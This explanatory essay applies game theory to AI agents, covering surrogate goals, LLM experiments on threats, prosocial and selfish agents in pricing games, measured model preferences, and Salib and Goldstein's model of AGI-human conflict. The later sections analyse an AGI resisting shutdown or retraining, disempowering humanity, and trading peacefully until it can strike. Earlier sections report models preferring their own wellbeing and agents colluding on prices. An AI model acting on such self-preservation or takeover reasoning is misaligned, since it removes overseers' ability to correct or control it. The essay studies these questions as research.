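Bob still loses the market as often as before, but a failed threat no longer hurts him. Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the change. This works only under certain conditions:

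- Carrying out either threat must cost Alice the same. If she had to burn $200 to have the same effect, she would go back to advertising. If $20 were enough, failed threats would cost her less and she would have a reason to make more of them.
- The agent must give both threats equal weight. If it gave in to only 40 percent of threats to burn money, Alice would gain nothing on average from making them.
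- Alice must believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Otherwise she will expect it to ignore her, since burning her own money does Bob no harm.

Bob may find the last condition hard to meet because he will often want to break his commitment. When Alice threatens to burn $100, his agent may give up a market worth $200 to prevent something Bob doesn't care about. If Bob can override the agent at that moment, Alice can predict that he will, and she will threaten to advertise instead. The surrogate goal therefore conflicts with keeping an off switch. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) is part of a line of research on safe Pareto improvements with commitments that others can verify afterward.

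### Why wouldn't Alice just make the original threat?

Even if all these conditions hold, Alice can still threaten to advertise. If the costs and weights are exactly equal, she has no reason to prefer either threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice does not understand surrogate goals or ignores them, the agent would refuse more often and Bob would suffer more advertising.

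The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, suggests in its research agenda that the agent should care slightly more about the surrogate. If the agent responds to $95 of burnt money as it would to $100 of advertising, a 5 percent discount, Alice gains $52 on average from threatening to burn money and $50 from threatening to advertise. A bigger discount can also make up for her doubts about whether the goal is real. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is fake and the agent will refuse, she needs a discount of about 17 percent for the switch to be worthwhile. But a discount also makes threatening Bob more profitable, so he can't use a larger one to make up for very strong doubts.

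Another objection is that people may demand more once conflict would hurt them less, much as an insured driver may take less care. If both sides do this, they will reach fewer agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two safeguards. An agent could make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement. Or it could make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent could meet the first safeguard but not the second if it demanded 60 percent from everyone because it expected most of them to take part, when it would otherwise have demanded 50. How an outsider could verify either safeguard is an open question. There is also a risk that Bob will settle his bargaining position before his agent has the surrogate goal, since he can then demand more knowing that the agent's failures won't hurt him.

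There may also be several safe Pareto improvements, with each side preferring a different one. Choosing between them is another bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation. Each agent bargains as it otherwise would, but if the result is a conflict, both propose better outcomes and accept one that they have both proposed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, and no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. One condition is that each agent can check how the other would have behaved against a different opponent. People can't do this with each other, and it would be hard to do with a large neural network.

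Bob could instead instruct his agent never to give in to threats, and if Alice believed him, she would stop making them. A surrogate goal is better than the default, but this does not show that it is better than every alternative. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for the idea. The main argument for a surrogate goal is that it lets Alice keep her bargaining power, so she has no reason to fight it. A refusal to give in would take that power away, and she could respond by committing to carry out her threats regardless. The two commitments together would produce the conflict that Bob wants to avoid.

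### Can a language model hold a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spend money spreading rumours about him, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

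The researchers first had to get the models to respond sensibly to ordinary threats. Some models never gave in to anything, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote longer instructions that produced more varied answers and told the models not to give in to pointless threats. They then compared four methods:

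- Prompting: the instructions explain the surrogate goal and give examples of how to recognise threats against it.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it did to the ordinary versions.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, asks it to translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asks for a decision.
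- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translation step: the same procedure, with a model trained on 71 pairs of threats doing the translation.

The program sends each of the three questions in a separate conversation. The prompt for the model's decision includes only the translated threat. If it also included the fact that the real threat was harmless to the model's user, the model might be less likely to give in.

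The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, three-step scaffolding was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. Training the translation step separately made no clear difference to the conclusion. With fine-tuning or scaffolding, the models showed no measurable change in how they responded to ordinary threats.

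A surrogate goal should affect only responses to threats. To test for side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. Scaffolding changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9, and prompting by a little over 5, or by more than 10 if the model couldn't reason step by step before answering. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on general ability. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do worse on standard tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but had no such effect on GPT-4.

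Scaffolding therefore looks like the best choice overall, though it works only if the model doesn't refuse to translate threats. GPT-3.5 refused so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared, so prompting alone might work better with current models.

The experiments test only whether agents give the two threats equal weight. No threatener took part, so the results don't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertising with a campaign of its own. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

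### Training agents to be selfish or Kantian

A surrogate goal changes how an agent responds in one kind of situation. Owners could also choose an agent's general attitude to other players. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow different utility functions. One cares only about its own payoff. The other follows a model that economists call *homo moralis*, based on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act as they could want everyone to act. Its utility is

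U = (1 − κ) · (own payoff, given what the other player is likely to do) + κ · (own payoff if the other player did the same).

The weight κ was 0.5. In Row and Column's original prisoner's dilemma, Row cooperates if κ is above one third, whatever she expects Column to do, whereas an inequity-averse player's choice depends on what she expects Column to do.

Each training set contained 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. The payoffs varied, and each example included the reasoning that led from the utility function to the best strategy. To make the two types easier to tell apart, the researchers mostly chose payoffs for which each type's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as altruists. They tested the models on six versions of the game and compared them with 112 people from an earlier experiment.

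| Player | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kantian version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Before training, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, whereas people cooperated more when the payoff for cooperating was higher. The model still cooperated at a high rate whether its prompt told it to be self-interested or moral. Training changed its behaviour much more, but not always as intended. The version trained to be self-interested always cooperated when it moved first, even though it should often have defected given its stated expectations about the other player. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of the training examples rewarded cooperating first.

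The researchers then tested the models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. All three versions answered that a car should sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The researchers also asked each version to rate, from 0 to 100, its willingness to buy a car programmed to do this.

| Passenger besides the buyer | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
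|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues read this as the self-interested version responding to personal stakes and the Kantian version applying one rule to everyone. But the self-interested version's willingness to buy a car that protected its passengers was 0 when a family member was aboard, which is hard to see as self-interest. The Kantian version's answers were also close to those of the untrained model, so the dilemmas are weak evidence that it had learned a general moral principle.

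The last test used the pricing game from Fish and colleagues' study of collusion, in which the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The table shows average prices at the end of the runs.

| Pair of agents | Prompt about protecting profits | Prompt about the benefits of lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Both self-interested | 1.726 | 1.475 |
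| Both Kantian | 1.639 | 1.436 |

Kantian agents charged the least under both prompts, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such training could reduce collusion. This is surprising because a seller who asks what would happen if her rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more. Under the researchers' demand formula, two sellers with κ at 0.5 would each charge about 1.71 in a single round. The trained agents charged less than this even with the prompt about profits, so their utility function doesn't explain their low prices. Each of these pairs had only three runs per prompt, so it isn't clear how reliable the difference is.

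### Who gains from a prosocial agent?

Prosocial agents, which take other players' interests into account, can make both owners better off if both have one. But each owner may prefer that only the other owner has one. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma used by Lu and colleagues show why. Mutual cooperation is worth 65 to each player and mutual defection 25. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 10. Lu and colleagues didn't pair their two trained versions in the prisoner's dilemma, so these payoffs illustrate the problem without testing it.

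Suppose each agent is equally likely to move first, and both know what kind of opponent they face. A Kantian agent cooperates when it moves first and otherwise copies the other's move. A fully self-interested agent always defects when it moves second. When it moves first, it cooperates with a Kantian agent, because it expects the Kantian agent to cooperate in return. The owners' average payoffs are then:

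| | Owner 2 has a Kantian agent | Owner 2 has a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 has a Kantian agent | 65, 65 | 37.5, 77.5 |
| Owner 1 has a selfish agent | 77.5, 37.5 | 25, 25 |

Choosing an agent is another game of Chicken. A selfish agent exploits a Kantian one whenever the Kantian one moves first, but an owner who expects to face a selfish agent still does better with a Kantian agent, as long as the other side can see its type. If a selfish opponent wrongly expects the Kantian agent to be selfish too, the opponent defects when moving first, and the Kantian agent's average payoff falls to 17.5. An owner facing a selfish opponent could do better still with an agent that cooperates in response to cooperation but doesn't cooperate first with a known exploiter. That agent would average 45 if the opponent knew how it behaved.

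The pricing experiment shows much less exploitation. When Lu and colleagues paired a self-interested agent with a Kantian one and used the prompt about profits, the self-interested agent charged slightly less on average (1.656 against 1.683). At those prices, it would earn about 30.5 per round and the Kantian agent about 28.5. Two Kantian agents would earn about 28.6 each at their own average prices, so the Kantian agent's owner would lose almost nothing by facing a selfish rival. Exploitation may be worse in other kinds of bargaining, as with the language models that gave away chips at a loss.

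Owners could protect themselves by making the choice conditional, as the two countries did with their armies. Each would use a Kantian agent only if the other did too, which would give both owners 65. They would need a reliable way to inspect each other's agents. Regulators might also want to inspect the agents, because two shops would have a reason to keep prices high if each shop's agent cared about the other shop's profits. An agent that also counted the customers' losses would cost its owner money.

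## Do AI systems bring preferences of their own into the game?

A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and from annotators' judgements, so it may favour some outcomes whatever its owner asks for. An owner who gives an agent selfish or Kantian preferences assumes that they will replace any leanings it already has. Assistance games rest on a stronger assumption, that the AI has no payoff except the person's.

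People who say that an AI system has preferences may mean any of these things:

- Its designer has written down a payoff, such as the profit of the firm it sets prices for.
- Its choices follow a stable pattern that a utility function fits.
- It wants something, in the sense that getting it or not matters to the system itself.

Game theory requires only that a system's choices follow a stable pattern. A shopkeeper competing with a pricing agent has to predict how it will respond if she cuts her price, but she doesn't need to know whether it minds losing customers. Reading the payoff written for a system isn't enough to establish the pattern, because the system may not follow that payoff. The version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained to be self-interested still cooperated every time it moved first.

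### Asking a model to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two events it would prefer. The model could answer only A or B. The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options.

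They then gave each event x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If two events have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the model should pick the better one 76 percent of the time. With spreads of 0.5, it should do so 92 percent of the time. The formula works much like the Bradley-Terry model, but it lets a model be less decided about some events than about others.

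One test of coherence was how often a model's preferences among three events were circular. Answering by coin toss would make a quarter of all triples circular, but for the largest models fewer than 1 percent were. Another test was whether the fitted utilities predicted answers left out of the fit. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge exam did better on both tests. They also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires.

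Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Coherence is weaker evidence of a model having its own preferences than it may seem. A model that had only learned how people tend to rank events would also answer coherently, and a more capable model would have learned this better. The researchers found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other, and they suggest this is because the models' training data overlaps. For game theory, though, it doesn't matter where the pattern comes from, as long as it holds when the model is playing.

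### Does the pattern hold when the question changes?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives but asked GPT-4o to rate how strongly it favoured saving people from one country over another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries, as in the original study. It chose "no preference" for every pair among 11 countries when that option was added as a fifth point.

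Mazeika and colleagues had already considered indifference. They noticed that undecided models tend to pick the same letter whichever event it stands for, so asking the question in both orders produces an even split. Indifference alone therefore shouldn't produce a ranking of countries. A person with a mild prejudice might behave as GPT-4o did, choosing the neutral answer when there is one and revealing a leaning when there isn't. But the experiment with a neutral answer still matters for predicting behaviour, because an agent that distributes medicine can usually treat two countries equally, and we can't learn from a forced choice whether it would.

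Khan's team also found large effects from changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing a survey's answer options in reverse order. These effects were often larger than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries.

Mazeika's team reported that the utilities they measured changed little when prompts were translated, contained typing errors or included long stretches of unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order stayed nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. For example, the models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it. The finer order and the sizes of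 the gaps between outcomes were much less stable.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between some contexts | Typical change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |

The last column takes the ratio of two outcomes' utilities and compares its highest value across contexts with its lowest, for the median pair of outcomes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one outcome might be worth twice as much as another in a news article and more than seven times as much in a Reddit post. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had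 no context.

Some of these changes look bigger than they are, because a ratio can jump when one of the utilities is close to zero. Still, the results suggest that the broad ranking of measured utilities may be enough to analyse a pure equilibrium when the outcomes are as different as a death and a small debt. Mixed equilibria and negotiations are harder to analyse because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which vary with what the model is writing.

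Similar doubts apply when a model estimates someone else's preferences. If it estimates that a lamp is worth 30 dollars to a user and a chair 50, it should also estimate that she would need 20 dollars to accept the lamp instead of the chair at the same price. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares estimates of this kind and finds that they are inconsistent with each other.

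### Will a model work for what it prefers?

People usually try harder to win the prizes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, do the same. They first repeated the pairwise choices and found the same coherence that Mazeika's team had found. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the answers left out of the fit.

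The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition described in the prompt. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

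| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" against told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, so they evidently weren't already doing their best. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. But their own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote across 8,400 pairs.

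Perhaps the models treated the sponsor as fictional. That would also explain why a stronger preference had no effect, but not why harmful outcomes had one. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and this training may apply even in fiction. The rankings may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their work. A utility function fitted to choices between sentences may therefore predict other choices, but not how much effort a model puts into a task.

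### What do repeated games show?

Laboratory games come closer to the situations that game theory describes, because another player responds. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many games in which each player had two options. The models played a fixed number of rounds against each other and against programs with simple, human-like strategies. They did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where looking after oneself is an advantage, and badly in games that require coordination.

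In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected even once. In a game like Bach or Stravinsky, it failed to take turns with a partner that alternated between the two options.

GPT-4 may stop cooperating out of vengeance, but a purely selfish player might also stop because it expects more defections. Similarly, a player that cooperates may care about the other player, or it may be protecting its own future payoffs. The last round helps to distinguish these motives, since a selfish player then has no future payoffs to protect. GPT-4's failure to take turns looks like a mistake in strategy, because it coordinated better with the same payoffs when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

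In Lu and colleagues' experiments, untrained GPT-4o nearly always cooperated after the other player had cooperated. Selfishness can't explain this, because the other player had already moved. Concern for the other player doesn't explain it well either, because the model's choices depended little on how much it gave up by cooperating. A simpler explanation is that it follows a rule such as "return a favour", which it could have learned from the many descriptions of this game.

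Other studies suggest that models imitate what they have read. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more in some pairings when the repeated prisoner's dilemma was in French than when it was in Arabic or Mandarin, although the payoffs were the same. Mazeika's team had found that GPT-4o's ranking of events hardly depended on the language. Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had models play users, AI developers and regulators. GPT-4o behaved differently when the game lasted ten rounds instead of one, while repetition affected Mistral Large less in one version of the game.

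Newer models haven't converged on one way of playing either, judging by the title of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compares models across developers and generations.

Researchers can separate a model's preferences from its strategy by estimating its utility function from simple choices and checking whether that function also explains the model's play. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen kinds of choice task, such as dividing money or choosing from a list of prices, because no single task reveals every part of the utility function. Lu and colleagues report that Cook and colleagues (2026) found that preferences about inequality were economically sensible in simple choices, but shifted with the framing and became less stable in complex tasks that unfold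 over time.

### Why a human and an AI might each strike first

Future systems may have more stable goals and pursue them over long periods. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what would happen if such a system's goals differed from ours. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system that shared more of its owner's goals would be more useful, so the owner would have a reason to switch off or retrain the AGI, and the AGI would have a reason to resist.

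Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humanity attacks by shutting the AI down or reprogramming it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum that builds on their article, gives the following payoffs, with humanity's first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humanity alone |
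|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humanity leaves the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking gets each side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both would gain from a promise of peace, but no court could enforce one, because if either side broke it, the other would no longer be able to sue.

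Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. They also doubt that giving it a right not to be switched off would work. Such a right would help the AI only by making people worse off, so people would be tempted to withdraw it, and the AI would know that.

They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce. Both sides would gain from it, and a war would end all later trade.

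Suppose trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so mutual peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that is peaceful towards an attacker still gets nothing. Each side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade added 9,000, a 12.5 percent chance would be enough.

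The gains from trade also arrive slowly. If each side gains 200 a year and values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's, trade is worth 4,000 in total. At 80 percent it is worth 1,000, less than the 2,000 needed to make a surprise attack unattractive. The proposal therefore depends on both sides being patient.

### Are these the right payoffs?

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. *From Conflict to Coexistence* argues that the first AGI will probably emerge in an economy that already relies on AI, and that the AGI will rely on people to run power stations and data centres. The post first considers moderate dependence, where peace is worth 3,500 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 3,000 to humanity but 4,000 to the AGI. Humanity would now prefer peace if the AGI were peaceful, but the AGI still does better by attacking, so humanity attacks too.

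With deeper dependence, peace is worth 4,000 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 2,000 to humanity and 3,000 to the AI. Mutual peace is then an equilibrium without any new rights. These numbers are also invented, but they show that Salib and Goldstein's dilemma isn't inevitable.

The model also simplifies by treating humanity as one player. In practice, a company might keep its contracts with an AI while a government prepared to shut it down. The model further assumes that the AI's goals are stable enough to plan around, but the experiments on current models give little reason to assume this. Salib and Goldstein can reply that their argument concerns AGI, which they define partly by its ability to carry out long-term plans.

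### Could either side trust a deal?

A legislature that gives AIs property can also take it away, so contract rights may seem no more credible than a right not to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would have a reason to keep honouring contracts, because they would gain from each one. This seems right while trade is going well, but it is less reassuring if people come to fear an AI that has grown rich through trade.

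Courts can enforce a contract only if someone can tell whether each side has kept it. If people offer an AI computing power in exchange for writing software, they might not be able to check whether the software contains a hidden flaw. The AI also has to decide whether the offer is real. Developers often test models with invented situations, so an AI that has seen many such tests has good reason to suspect that it will never receive the computing power.

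A deal also has to offer something that changes what the AI does. Zhou and Ackerman described a competition to their models that was a simple deal, offering an outcome the model ranked highly in return for good work, and it had no measurable effect. An AGI might respond differently, but a developer who plans to rely on deals can't decide what to offer from stated preferences alone.

### Would a much stronger AI still trade?

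Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs would still have reason to buy from people even if they became better than us at everything, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or check 10 machines, while a person can produce one unit of research or check one machine. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each machine it checks. If it gives a person 5 units to check the machine instead, it ends up with 5 more units, and she gets five times what she could have produced herself.

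According to the principle, both sides do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but the AI could also take what people have. If the land and electricity that support this person would let the AI produce another 20 units of research an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by hiring her. People would then need some way to make taking them less worthwhile for the AI.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal is "not a panacea" and that conflict could still break out in many ways. They argue that private rights would also make it possible to hold AIs to legal duties. An AI with property and customers has something to lose, so a fine or a ban on trading could deter it even when the threat of being switched off could not. These penalties work only while people and their institutions are strong enough to enforce them. An AI that expected to become more powerful than them could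 trade peacefully for years and attack once it no longer needed to trade.
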